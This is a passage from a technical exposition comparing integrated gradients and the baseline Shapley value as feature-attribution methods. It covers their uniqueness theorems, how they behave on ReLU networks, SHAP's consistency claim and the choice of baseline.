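For $x_1x_2^2$ on the unit square, the mixed derivative integrates to $\tfrac13$ below the diagonal and $\tfrac23$ above it. Half their difference is $-\tfrac16$, which matches the Shapley value of $x_2$ minus its integrated gradient, $\tfrac12-\tfrac23$. The two integrals are equal in every box only if the mixed derivative is constant, and then the only interaction is a multiple of $x_1x_2$.

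The converse requires agreement at more than one baseline. For $x_1^2x_2^2$ with a zero baseline, IG and the baseline Shapley value both give each feature half of the change in output. With baseline $(1,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, however, IG gives the first feature $\tfrac76$ and the baseline Shapley value gives it $\tfrac32$.

### Uniqueness on a small class

As we saw, additivity, a local form of dummy and a condition close to NDP leave only weighted averages over the orders in which the features can switch. Sun and Sundararajan add affine scale invariance (ASI) and anonymity. ASI makes the weights the same for every baseline and input, provided that it also covers reversed scales, which their version leaves out. Anonymity gives every order the same weight. Only one method then satisfies all the axioms, and IG and the baseline Shapley value both satisfy them, so their formulas describe the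 same method.

They study a small class because an analyst often knows the function before choosing a method. A theorem about all functions may exclude a method because of functions the analyst will never use. In their example from cost sharing, only the counterpart of the baseline Shapley value satisfies a certain set of axioms for all cost functions, but the Aumann–Shapley rule also satisfies them if marginal costs always rise.

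For an advertiser whose spending is clicks times cost per click, this theorem determines how to attribute the spending. It gives no reason to prefer IG to the baseline Shapley value for other functions. Adding proportionality would not provide one, because a function of $x_1+x_2$ belongs to the class only if it is at most quadratic, and both methods give proportional shares for those functions.

Whether a function is multilinear also depends on how we measure its features. The value of a square plot of land is multilinear in its area and the price per square metre, but not in its side length and that price. Affine changes of scale in individual features keep a function multilinear, but squaring a feature generally does not.

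### From polynomials to analytic functions

An axiom can exclude more attribution methods when it must hold for a larger class of functions. For example, the path from $(0,0)$ through $(\tfrac12,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$ to $(1,1)$ gives the same attributions as IG for $x_1x_2$, so symmetry cannot exclude the path based on that function. But for $(x_1+x_2)^3$, the path gives 4.75 to the first feature and 3.25 to the second, while symmetry requires 4 each.

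Powers of $x_1+x_2$ are enough to exclude every monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ except the diagonal. If the two attributions are equal for every power, the two features must increase at the same rate at every value of their sum. The published proof of the single-path theorem applies the symmetry axiom to a clipped product, which requires ReLUs, but the theorem holds even if only polynomials are considered.

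The next class consists of the real-analytic functions, which include networks with sigmoid units and softmax layers. These functions have continuous partial derivatives, so every path method has a value for every baseline and input. NDP or monotonicity extends the results for polynomials to this class by approximation, as in the earlier proofs. (The exponent rule with its continuity condition also needs the Taylor series to converge all the way to the input.)

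ReLU networks are not analytic. An analytic function that is constant on a small region is constant everywhere, but a ReLU is constant for negative inputs and increases for positive ones.

### Where IG has no value

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore use a third class, which contains networks with finitely many analytic and ReLU layers. The class also includes max units, because $\max(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$, but it excludes models with jumps, such as decision trees.

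In this class IG can fail to exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $F=\max(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The two features are equal everywhere on the straight line between these points, so raising $x_1$ slightly raises the output by the same amount, while lowering $x_1$ changes nothing. The partial derivative therefore does not exist anywhere on the line, and the IG integral is undefined. The baseline Shapley value depends only on the outputs at the corners of the square, and equals $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

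Such ties are common in images. With a black baseline, two equally bright pixels stay equal along the whole line. If part of an image has a uniform colour, neighbouring units in a convolutional layer receive identical inputs, and a max unit that compares them has tied inputs along the whole line.

Software still returns attributions where IG does not exist. Many programs set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. At a tie, the formula $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ then gives attributions of $(0,1)$, while the equivalent formula $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_1$ gives $(1,0)$, so computed IG can violate implementation invariance. The theorems don't cover these cases because they apply only to models, inputs and baselines for which IG exists.

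Near a tie, IG exists but is unstable. For the same function and baseline, the attributions are $(1.01,0)$ at the input $(1.01,1)$ and $(0,1.01)$ at $(1,1.01)$. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that with ReLU or max units there may be no limit on how fast IG changes with the input, but they found a limit for smoother models. If the slope in feature $i$ never exceeds $M$ in size, the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, and the feature has a range of width $w$, then its attribution changes at most $M+wL/2$ times as fast as the input.

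### When existence is not enough

IG can violate completeness even when all the partial derivatives exist on the line from the baseline to the input. Let $F$ be the median of three features, which a network can compute as the largest of the three pairwise minima. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $(0,0,0)$ to 1 at the input $(1,1,1)$. All three features are equal at each point of the line, so changing only one of them leaves the median unchanged. All three partial derivatives are therefore zero, and IG gives $(0,0,0)$, which sums to 0 instead of the 1 that completeness requires.

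This is a counterexample to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's claim that IG satisfies completeness wherever it exists. Lerma and Lucas had already stated a sufficient condition for completeness in 2021, that the model be differentiable at almost every point of the path, which is stronger than having partial derivatives there. The median is not differentiable on this line, because raising all three features together raises it, but raising any one alone does not.

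Lerma and Lucas also require the model to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The 2017 paper on IG assumed only that the model is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase function satisfies both assumptions and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. ReLU networks are Lipschitz continuous on a bounded box, so for them only the condition on the path needs checking.

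### Squeezing a network between analytic functions

Suppose a method satisfies linearity and NDP and agrees with IG on all analytic functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that it also agrees with IG on a network $F$ by bounding the attribution of one feature at a time. Here is the argument for a feature $i$ that increases from baseline to input.

1. Take analytic functions $F_m$ whose slopes in feature $i$ never exceed that of $F$, stay within a fixed bound and approach the slope of $F$ wherever it exists. The paper takes this sequence from the 2022 work of Lundstrom and colleagues.
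2. The difference $F-F_m$ never falls when feature $i$ rises, but it may fall when another feature moves toward its input value. Add a linear function $\ell$ of the other features that is steep enough to prevent this.
3. By NDP, the attribution of feature $i$ for $F-F_m+\ell$ is non-negative. The function $\ell$ does not contain feature $i$ and contributes nothing, so $A_i(F)\ge A_i(F_m)=\mathrm{IG}_i(F_m)$.
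4. As $m$ grows, $\mathrm{IG}_i(F_m)$ tends to $\mathrm{IG}_i(F)$, so $A_i(F)\ge\mathrm{IG}_i(F)$.
5. Functions with slopes above that of $F$ give the opposite inequality.

For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,1)$ and input $(3,2)$, the slope in $x_1$ is 0 where $x_1<x_2$ and 1 where $x_1>x_2$. The straight path from baseline to input crosses $x_1=x_2$ at its midpoint, so IG gives $(1.5,0.5)$. We can replace the step in the slope with a steep analytic curve, shifted slightly to one side to stay below the step or to the other to stay above it. If the curves rise where $x_1-x_2$ is near $0.1$ and $-0.1$, the first attribution must lie between about 1.35 and 1.65. Moving them to $\pm0.01$ narrows the range to between 1.485 and 1.515.

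At a tie, the range never narrows. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the difference $x_1-x_2$ is always zero, so the lower curve stays near 0 and the upper curve near 1, however close together the two curves are. We learn only that the attribution lies between 0 and 1. The median has the same problem, because its slope in $x_1$ takes the values 0 and 1 arbitrarily close to the line.

The squeeze argument therefore requires almost all of the line from the baseline to the input to avoid the model's kinks, the points where the network is not locally analytic. This is a stronger condition than the existence of IG. The proof works for any set of axioms that includes linearity and NDP, however those axioms determine the method on analytic functions.

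The theorem about averages over monotone paths extends in a similar way. Lundstrom and colleagues divide the box into open regions, where the network is analytic, and boundaries with no volume. If almost all paths, by weight, are on the boundaries for zero total time, the method uses the same weighted average for the network as for smooth models.

### Monotonicity without derivatives

Symmetric monotonicity compares partial derivatives, so it does not apply directly to a model with kinks. One remedy is to keep the axiom for analytic functions and add NDP for the squeeze. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also offer a version that makes NDP unnecessary as a separate axiom. It compares the effects of small steps instead of derivatives. Write $x+ze_i$ for the point $x$ with $z$ added to feature $i$. The axiom applies to two features that both change if, at every point $x$ of the box,

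$$\frac{F(x+ze_i)-F(x)}{z}\le\frac{G(x+ze_j)-G(x)}{z}$$

for all sufficiently small steps $z\neq0$. It then requires feature $i$ to get no more per unit of change under $F$ than feature $j$ gets under $G$. As before, a feature that does not change gets zero. They call this *$C^0$-symmetric monotonicity*, where $C^0$ is the usual symbol for continuous functions.

We get NDP by comparing $F$ with a model that always outputs zero. If $F$ never falls as feature $i$ rises from its baseline value to its input value, the left-hand side is never negative, and neither is the attribution. For a feature that decreases, we apply the same argument to $-F$. The argument requires the steps to stay between baseline and input, but the published definition does not. For example, $|x_1|$ never falls as $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1, but a step from 0 to a negative value raises it, so the ratio is negative.

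The new axiom should also imply the old one for analytic functions. The proof needs one step beyond the definition of a derivative, although Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that the result follows immediately from that definition. In the earlier comparison of $F=x_1x_2$ in its first feature with $G=x_2^2/2$ in its second, both derivatives equal $x_2$, but the ratios for a small step $z$ are $x_2$ and $x_2+z/2$, so the inequality fails for every negative $z$. If we add $\delta x_2$ to $G$ for some small $\delta>0$, the second ratio becomes $x_2+z/2+\delta$ and the inequality holds for all small steps. Linearity, dummy and completeness imply that the extra term adds exactly $\delta$ to the attribution per unit, and letting $\delta$ shrink to zero gives the old axiom.

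### Smoothing the network

Another way to connect the two classes is to replace every ReLU in a network by the analytic function *softplus*,

$$s_\alpha(z)=\frac{\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})}{\alpha},$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that if almost all of the line avoids the kinks, IG for the smoothed network converges to IG for the original. Away from the kinks, the slopes of the smoothed network approach those of the original. They also stay within a fixed bound for large $\alpha$, so their averages along the line converge too.

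For $\min(x_1,x_2)=x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, IG gives $(1,0)$. For the smoothed versions, IG gives approximately $(0.72,0.85)$ for $\alpha=1$, $(0.97,0.10)$ for $\alpha=10$ and $(0.997,0.010)$ for $\alpha=100$.

The limit does not give a well-defined IG at a tie, because there it depends on how the network computes the function. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ at $(1,1)$, smoothing gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for every $\alpha$. Applying a ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2))+x_2$ is the same function, but smoothing both ReLUs gives $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ for every $\alpha$.

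Lundstrom and Razaviyayn present the result as showing that IG extends uniquely to ReLU networks, but it shows only that IG is continuous under this kind of smoothing. The baseline Shapley value is also continuous in this sense, even at ties, because the outputs at the corners converge. The result also does not exclude the earlier method that adds a correction to IG at a kink, since that method agrees with IG on every smoothed network and differs only on the ReLU network itself. To exclude it, we would have to adopt continuity under smoothing as an axiom.

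The table gives the theorem numbers from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn where they exist, with the conditions on kinks and Taylor series corrected.

| Theorem | Functions covered | What extends it to networks with kinks |
|---|---|---|
| Multilinear uniqueness (Sun and Sundararajan) | Multilinear functions plus functions of one feature | No extension |
| Averages over monotone paths (5 and 7) | Networks, if almost all paths by weight spend no time on kinks | NDP |
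| Symmetry and ASI (8) | Networks for which IG exists | The assumption that the method uses a single path |
| Proportionality and ASI (9) | Networks, if almost all of the line avoids kinks | NDP |
| Symmetric monotonicity (10 and 11) | Networks, if almost all of the line avoids kinks | NDP or $C^0$-symmetric monotonicity |
| Exponent rule, with linearity (12) | Analytic functions whose Taylor series converge, with their derivatives, on the box | No extension without a further continuity axiom |

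## Axiom sets that single out the Shapley value instead

The baseline Shapley value also has uniqueness theorems. Sundararajan and Najmi state one that uses their axioms for IG but replaces proportionality with demand monotonicity.

### Demand monotonicity

In cost sharing, this axiom means that a customer who orders more never pays less. For a model, take a function $F$ that never falls when feature $i$ rises, and two inputs $x$ and $z$ that differ only in that feature, with $z_i>x_i$. *Demand monotonicity* requires

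$$A_i(z,x',F)\ge A_i(x,x',F).$$

The baseline Shapley value satisfies it. In each order, the credit for feature $i$ is the output just after its switch minus the output just before. Raising the feature's input value cannot lower the first output and does not change the second.

IG violates it. Take $F=\min(x_1,1)\,x_2$ with a zero baseline, so that $x_1$ counts only up to 1. At the input $(1,1)$, IG gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Now raise $x_1$ to 2. The output is still 1, but on the straight line to $(2,1)$ the first feature reaches 1 at the halfway point, and its slope is zero from there on. Its attribution falls to

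$$\mathrm{IG}_1=2\int_0^{1/2}t\,dt=\tfrac14,$$

and the second feature gets $\tfrac34$. At the input $(a,1)$ with $a\ge1$, the first feature gets $1/(2a)$, which tends to zero as $a$ grows. The baseline Shapley value is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for every such $a$.

The same thing can happen without a kink. For the smooth function $(1-e^{-x_1})\,x_2$ with $x_2=1$, IG's attribution to the first feature falls from 0.30 at $x_1=2$ to 0.19 at $x_1=5$ and 0.10 at $x_1=10$, although the output keeps rising. In both examples, when the final value of $x_1$ is larger, $x_1$ passes through the range where it most affects the output earlier on the path, while $x_2$ is still small.

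The attribution can even fall when the feature makes a large difference. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a zero baseline, we saw that IG gives $(1,0)$ at the input $(1,3)$, but at $(4,3)$ it gives $(0,3)$. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 4 triples the output, and the attribution to $x_1$ drops from 1 to 0. The baseline Shapley value goes from $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ to $(\tfrac32,\tfrac32)$. (Sundararajan and Najmi also compare the two methods on this function, at the input $(5,1)$, but their figures of 2.5 and −1.5 for the baseline Shapley value are wrong. By their own definition it gives $\tfrac12$ to each feature.)

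The axiom, together with completeness, linearity and dummy, also restricts attributions for models that are not monotone. Suppose the slope of $F$ in feature $i$ always lies between $m$ and $M$. Then $F-mx_i$ and $Mx_i-F$ are both non-decreasing in feature $i$. Raising the feature by $\delta$ must therefore change its attribution by at least $m\delta$ and at most $M\delta$.

### The theorem for cost sharing

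Friedman and Moulin proved that among cost-sharing methods that satisfy additivity and dummy, scale invariance and demand monotonicity characterize the *random order values*. These work like the baseline Shapley value, except that the possible orders may have unequal fixed weights. Adding symmetry makes the weights equal, which leaves only the Shapley–Shubik rule, the cost-sharing counterpart of the baseline Shapley value.

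The theorem's axioms imply that only the corners of the box between baseline and input matter, so this need not be assumed separately. We can see how by thinking in terms of paths. Friedman showed that scale-invariant paths generate all scale-invariant methods and that demand-monotonic paths generate all demand-monotonic ones. The following argument, which is independent of both papers, shows that only paths along the edges of the box have both properties.

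Scale invariance requires a method based on one monotone path to stretch that path to fit each input. For $\min(x_1,1)\,x_2$ and an input $(a,1)$ with $a\ge1$, the attribution to $x_1$ is the average value of $x_2$ while $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1. As $a$ grows, the interval from 0 to 1 covers a smaller, earlier part of the movement of $x_1$ from 0 to $a$. Since $x_2$ never decreases along the path, the average cannot rise. Demand monotonicity prevents it from falling, so $x_2$ must stay constant while $x_1$ moves. The same argument with the two features exchanged shows that $x_1$ must stay constant while $x_2$ moves.

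So the two features move one after the other. With more features, the same holds for every pair, so the path switches them one at a time in some order. Averaging over several paths does not change this, because no path produces a rise that could offset a fall on another.

### What carries over to models

Sundararajan and Najmi state that the baseline Shapley value is the only attribution method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance (ASI), demand monotonicity and symmetry. Like their list for IG, this one omits completeness, so a method that gives half the baseline Shapley value also satisfies all five axioms.

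Their proof uses the same flawed reduction to cost sharing as their theorem on IG. Non-decreasing positivity (NDP) fills the gap in both proofs, but here demand monotonicity is nearly enough by itself. If an unchanged feature gets zero and $F$ never falls when the feature rises, demand monotonicity ensures that raising the feature from its baseline value cannot make its attribution negative, which is the missing premise. So the theorem holds if we add completeness and the mild condition that unchanged features get zero. The counterexample to the reduction, which assigns a single feature $F(x')-F(x)$, violates demand monotonicity.

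### Which axiom excludes which rival

The table compares four methods for two features. The third is the average of IG and the baseline Shapley value. The fourth uses a path that runs once around the box between baseline and input, then goes straight to the input.

| Axiom | IG | Baseline Shapley | Equal average | Looping path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
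| ASI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| NDP | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A single path | yes | no | no | yes |
| Proportionality | yes | no | no | no |
| Exponent rule for monomials | yes | no | no | no |
| Symmetric monotonicity | yes | no | no | no |
| Consistency under rotation, keeping the path | yes | no | no | no |
| Demand monotonicity | no | yes | no | no |

In the theorem on symmetry and ASI, the single-path premise excludes the baseline Shapley value and the average, and symmetry excludes the looping path. In each of the other theorems for IG, one axiom excludes all three. Demand monotonicity alone excludes IG, the average and the looping path, which leaves the baseline Shapley value.

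The average of the two methods violates both demand monotonicity, which the Shapley value satisfies, and proportionality, which integrated gradients satisfies. For $\min(x_1,1)\,x_2$ with $x_2=1$, the average lowers the first attribution from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac38$ when $x_1$ rises from 1 to 2. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(1,2)$, it gives $(9.5,17.5)$, which is not proportional to the inputs. Any other fixed mixture of the two methods also violates both axioms.

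The axioms that exclude none of these four methods are still needed to exclude others. Dividing the change in output equally among all features satisfies every axiom of the baseline Shapley theorem (in the version with NDP) except dummy. Switching the features in one fixed order satisfies every axiom except symmetry.

The most interesting of these other rivals is *serial cost sharing*, the third method in Friedman and Moulin's title. With a zero baseline and non-negative inputs, it uses the path

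$$\gamma_i(t)=\min(t,x_i).$$

All features grow at the same absolute rate, and each stops when it reaches its input value. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 only adds a last stretch to the path of $x_1$, so the method satisfies demand monotonicity. It also satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, NDP and symmetry, and it uses only one path. Only ASI excludes it, because changing a feature's units can change the attributions. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the method gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. If we halve the unit of the first feature, the same case becomes $y_1x_2/2$ at $(2,1)$, and the attributions become $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$.

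This matters for images, where all pixels share one scale and the argument for ASI is weakest. From a black baseline, the serial path caps the photograph's brightness at a gradually rising level. Someone who wants demand monotonicity for pixels but doesn't need ASI can therefore keep a single path and avoid half-switched images.

### Properties that no method can combine

Friedman and Moulin studied four axioms on top of additivity and dummy: scale invariance, demand monotonicity, average cost pricing for like goods, and an upper bound on what a customer pays when the goods are alike. Three pairs are possible, and each characterizes one kind of method:

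- Scale invariance and demand monotonicity give the random order values.
- Demand monotonicity and the upper bound give serial cost sharing.
- Scale invariance and average cost pricing give the Aumann–Shapley rule.

No other combination of the four is compatible with additivity and dummy. In particular, no method that satisfies these two axioms also satisfies both demand monotonicity and average cost pricing (the cost-sharing form of proportionality).

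A small example proves this last conflict for attribution, using only completeness, linearity and dummy in addition. Let the baseline be zero, and compare two functions:

$$F=\min(x_1+x_2,1),\qquad H=\min(x_1,1)+\min(x_2,1)-\min(x_1+x_2,1).$$

$F$ depends only on the sum $x_1+x_2$ and equals 1 at both $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$, so proportionality gives the first feature $\tfrac12$ at $(1,1)$ and $\tfrac23$ at $(2,1)$. In $H$, the term $\min(x_1,1)$ contributes 1 to the first feature at both points, and $\min(x_2,1)$ contributes nothing to it. By linearity, the first feature's attribution under $H$ is $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$ at $(1,1)$ and $1-\tfrac23=\tfrac13$ at $(2,1)$. This decrease violates demand monotonicity, because $H$ never falls when $x_1$ rises for non-negative inputs.

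The two axioms conflict only because linearity ties the attributions for $F$ to those for $H$. For $F$ alone there is no conflict, since the proportional share of $x_1$ goes up. Without linearity, we can satisfy both axioms on non-negative inputs, for instance by using proportional shares for functions of the sum and the baseline Shapley value for everything else. That would be a poor way to explain models, because a tiny change to the model could change which rule applies.

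### The uniqueness claim for SHAP

Most people who use Shapley values to explain models know a different uniqueness theorem. In 2017, the same year as the uniqueness claim for IG, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, which treats features as players in a cooperative game. The value of a set of features is the model's output when all other features are switched off by some rule, and SHAP computes the Shapley value of this game. If the rule replaces switched-off features with their baseline values, the result is the baseline Shapley value.

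Lundberg and Lee claimed that three properties determine the attributions:

- *Local accuracy.* The attributions sum to the model's output minus its value with all features off.
- *Missingness.* A feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- *Consistency.* If switching feature $i$ on adds at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, then $i$ gets at least as much in the first model.

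Lundberg and Lee based the claim on a theorem about games that Young published in 1985, which also assumes symmetry. They argued that consistency already implies symmetry, but it does not. In 2020, Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample, a method that switches the features on in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting change in output. For $x_1x_2x_3$, with all features going from 0 to 1, the last feature gets 1 and the others get nothing. The method violates symmetry but has all three properties.

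*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, works through the claim and finds further errors. It proves the counterexample for any number of features and locates the mistake in a step that swaps two features, which is valid only assuming symmetry.

The axioms also needed correcting. Lundberg and Lee did not specify which features their symmetry condition covers. If it covers absent features too, as their wording of consistency suggests, no method can satisfy it together with local accuracy and missingness. Suppose the first of two features is present and the second is absent, and either one alone would raise the output from 0 to 1. Missingness requires the second feature to get zero, so symmetry requires the first to get zero too. The attributions then sum to 0, but local accuracy requires them to sum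 to 1.

The printed formula is also wrong. Van Batenburg gives an example with three features, of which two are present and each adds 1 to the output. The formula gives each of the two $\tfrac12$, so the attributions sum to 1 instead of 2. When no feature is absent, the formula contains the factorial of −1, which is undefined. Van Batenburg's corrected theorem restricts symmetry and consistency to the features that are present and corrects the weights. The Shapley value is then the only method that satisfies these two restricted conditions as well as local accuracy and missingness.

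### Why this theorem excludes IG

Consistency resembles the monotonicity axioms for IG, and both go back to Young's 1985 work. But symmetric monotonicity compares slopes everywhere in the box, while consistency compares only the effects of switching features fully on. Consistency therefore requires two models with the same values at the corners of the box to get the same attributions. IG violates this requirement for $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline. The two models agree at every corner, but IG gives the first feature $\tfrac12$ in the first model and $\tfrac13$ in the second.

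Consistency thus assumes that intermediate values are irrelevant, which is true for the baseline Shapley value but not for IG. Friedman and Moulin's theorem is more informative because it derives this irrelevance from axioms about how attributions respond to changes in units and to larger inputs.

The SHAP theorem also takes the rule for switching features off as given, and different rules lead to very different attributions. One popular rule averages the model's output over all data points that agree with the input on the features present. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to a model that computes $y^2$ and ignores its other feature, $x$. In their data, the point $(5,5)$ is very rare, and nearly all other points are split evenly between $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$. At $(5,5)$ the output exceeds its average by 22.5. Either feature alone identifies the rare point, so each gets 11.25, even though the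 model ignores $x$. In their linear model of diabetes, seven of ten features had no effect on the output, yet this rule gave them non-zero attributions. The Shapley value still satisfies its axioms for the game, but a feature that the model ignores can change the game's payoffs.

The guarantees also fail when the Shapley value is applied layer by layer, as in Deep SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the attributions for a network computing $x_1x_2x_3$ are $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac12)$ if it computes $x_1x_2$ first, but $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ if it computes $x_2x_3$ first.

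### The case for demand monotonicity

People often read explanations side by side. Suppose a lender's model multiplies an applicant's payment record by her income, and counts income only up to a cap. Two applicants have the same record. One earns exactly the cap and the other earns twice as much, so they get the same score. Under IG, income gets half of the credit for the first applicant's score and a quarter for the second's. The second applicant could easily conclude that a higher income lowers her score. Sundararajan and Najmi raise this concern about the rule based on averages over the data, which, like IG, violates demand monotonicity. They point out that the user may come to believe that the model is not monotone when it is.

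With the baseline Shapley value, changing a feature's input changes its attribution by a weighted average of the resulting changes in output, taken over the ways of setting each other feature to its input or baseline value. Extra income above the cap never changes the output, so it cannot change the attribution to income.

The second applicant's attribution is lower because half of her income had no effect along the straight line between baseline and input. But she sees only the two attributions, without the path that explains the difference. For models with a fixed set of named features, where people compare cases, demand monotonicity seems the more important of the two axioms.

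### The case for proportionality

Proportionality is more compelling when the division into features is arbitrary. In the earlier model that outputs the cube of a customer's total savings, the baseline Shapley value of the 1,000-dollar account falls from 10 towards 8 as the bank splits the other 2,000 dollars into a growing number of equal deposits. IG gives the account 9 however the bank splits the money.

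Image resolution is a similar choice. Consider a model that averages the brightness in each of two regions and computes $x_1x_2^2$ from the averages, with both going from 0 to 1. If each region is a single pixel, the baseline Shapley value gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. If we double the resolution, so that each region has four equal pixels, the totals for the two regions become $(\tfrac38,\tfrac58)$. IG gives $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ at both resolutions. An explanation that changes with the grouping is hard to accept for pixels, or for bank transactions that can be grouped in many ways. Also, few people will ever compare two images that differ only in the brightness of one pixel.

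## Whether uniqueness is a reason to prefer integrated gradients

The axioms are a large part of IG's appeal, and the uniqueness theorems seem to turn them into a reason to choose it:

1. An attribution method ought to have certain properties.
2. Only IG has all of them.
3. Therefore we ought to use IG.

The argument is strongest when several different lists of properties support it. Proportionality, symmetric monotonicity and consistency under rotation are quite different ideas, yet each leads to IG when combined with suitable other axioms. Anyone who prefers another method has to reject at least one property on each list, and we can ask which and why. Sarpong and Commey add that a statement such as "IG satisfies completeness" is a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about one dataset or network. It doesn't need testing again for every new model, which is an advantage because experiments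 on attributions are hard to interpret.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that a method with these properties is good enough for the task. A method could be the only one with these properties and still be inadequate.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reach a weaker conclusion than the argument from uniqueness. They think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method, partly because some desirable axioms conflict in cost sharing. In their view, the axioms that set IG apart show where it is preferable, and they expect other properties to favour other methods elsewhere. For example, IG is preferable for dividing credit among interchangeable deposits, but the baseline Shapley value is preferable when applicants will compare explanations. This is a better use of the theorems, but it still assumes the axioms that both methods share.

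### Do attributions have to add up?

Completeness is the most disputed of the shared axioms. In the comments on Apollo Research's post, one commenter said we neither need nor want it, and doubted that any sensible method could satisfy it. Someone replied that attributions need some kind of normalization, because unbounded numbers would hardly count as attributions. Both said they were unsure.

When features interact, complete attributions generally don't tell us what would happen if we removed one of them. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, setting either feature to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each removal has an effect of 1. Completeness with a zero baseline requires the attributions to sum to 1, so they cannot both equal these effects. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at the same point, setting either feature to zero changes nothing, but the attributions must still sum to 1.

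The reply about normalization is only partly convincing, because completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but doesn't limit their individual sizes. For $x_1x_2$, the looping paths gave the attributions $(\tfrac12+n,\tfrac12-n)$, which satisfy completeness for every $n$. The axiom that limits individual attributions is non-decreasing positivity (NDP).

A better argument for completeness is that it prevents double counting. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on how language models multiply quantities computed from the same input. If the input is 3 and the two weights are 4 and 5, the product is $12\cdot15=180$. Multiplying the input by the gradient gives 360, because this counts the input once through each factor. Edin and colleagues correct the error by dividing by 2. IG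 gives 180 without a correction, because it multiplies the input by the average slope of $20x^2$ between 0 and 3, which is 60.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that completeness and dummy are too restrictive. They prove that if a method also satisfies linearity and a continuity condition, its attributions for a nearly linear model must be close to the gradient times the change in each feature. They worry that such methods may share the known faults of that formula, such as tending to highlight edges in images.

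The theorem's continuity condition requires that a small change in a model's outputs have a limited effect on its attributions. The baseline Shapley value satisfies this condition, but IG does not. For example, take $F=0.01\sin(1000(x_1-x_2))$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The output always stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but IG gives $(10,-10)$. The theorem therefore does not cover IG, although a similar conclusion is easy to reach, because if the gradient hardly changes along the line from baseline to input, its average is close to its value at the input. Agreement between methods on nearly linear models is hardly a fault. The sine example is more worrying because it shows that a variation too small to affect any prediction can dominate IG's explanation.

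### The choice of baseline

The theorems determine how to divide $F(x)-F(x')$ for a given baseline $x'$, but not which baseline to use. For $F=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives attributions $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, while $(0,1)$ gives $(1,0)$ because only the first feature changes. The total is the same in both cases because the output is 0 at both baselines.

More generally, the baseline $(0,b)$ gives

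$$\left(\frac{1+b}{2},\ \frac{1-b}{2}\right).$$

As $b$ goes from −1 to 1, this covers every division of the total into two non-negative shares. The axioms rule out choosing among these splits by bending the path, but we can still choose any of them by moving the baseline.

Sometimes the question suggests a baseline, as when an applicant asks why her score is lower than last year's. The right baseline is much less clear inside a network, and Apollo Research admits it has no principled way to choose one. Zero is simple, but a sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so zero activations in one layer do not produce zero activations in the next. Average activations have the same problem, because a layer's average activation usually differs from what the network computes from the previous layer's averages. With either choice, the attributions in one layer may not add up to the quantities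 that the next layer's attributions explain.

The choice of baseline also affects results on images. *Guided Integrated Gradients* measured how well attributions pick out the region that human annotators marked, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On ImageNet photographs, IG scored 0.655 with a black baseline and 0.689 when averaged over two random baselines. On retinal images, the black baseline scored higher, at 0.833 compared with 0.791 for random.

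The theorems also concern the exact integral, which software only approximates. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found a way to compute IG exactly for many networks. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the usual approximation had a mean relative error of 25 to 45%. Checking that the attributions have the right sum can miss such errors, because errors at different pixels can cancel out.

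### What complete attributions cannot tell us

The assumption that the axioms make a method good enough for the task has met the most serious challenge. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone who sees only the attributions can work out how the model behaves near the input. They considered two common tasks:

- *Recourse.* Would increasing a feature raise the output more than decreasing it?
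- *Spurious features.* Does the output respond at all to a modest change in a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

In each task the user decides between two hypotheses about the model. Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case rates at which the user correctly identifies each kind of model, and random guessing gives a sum of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if a method is complete and linear in their sense, no way of reading its attributions can achieve a higher sum.

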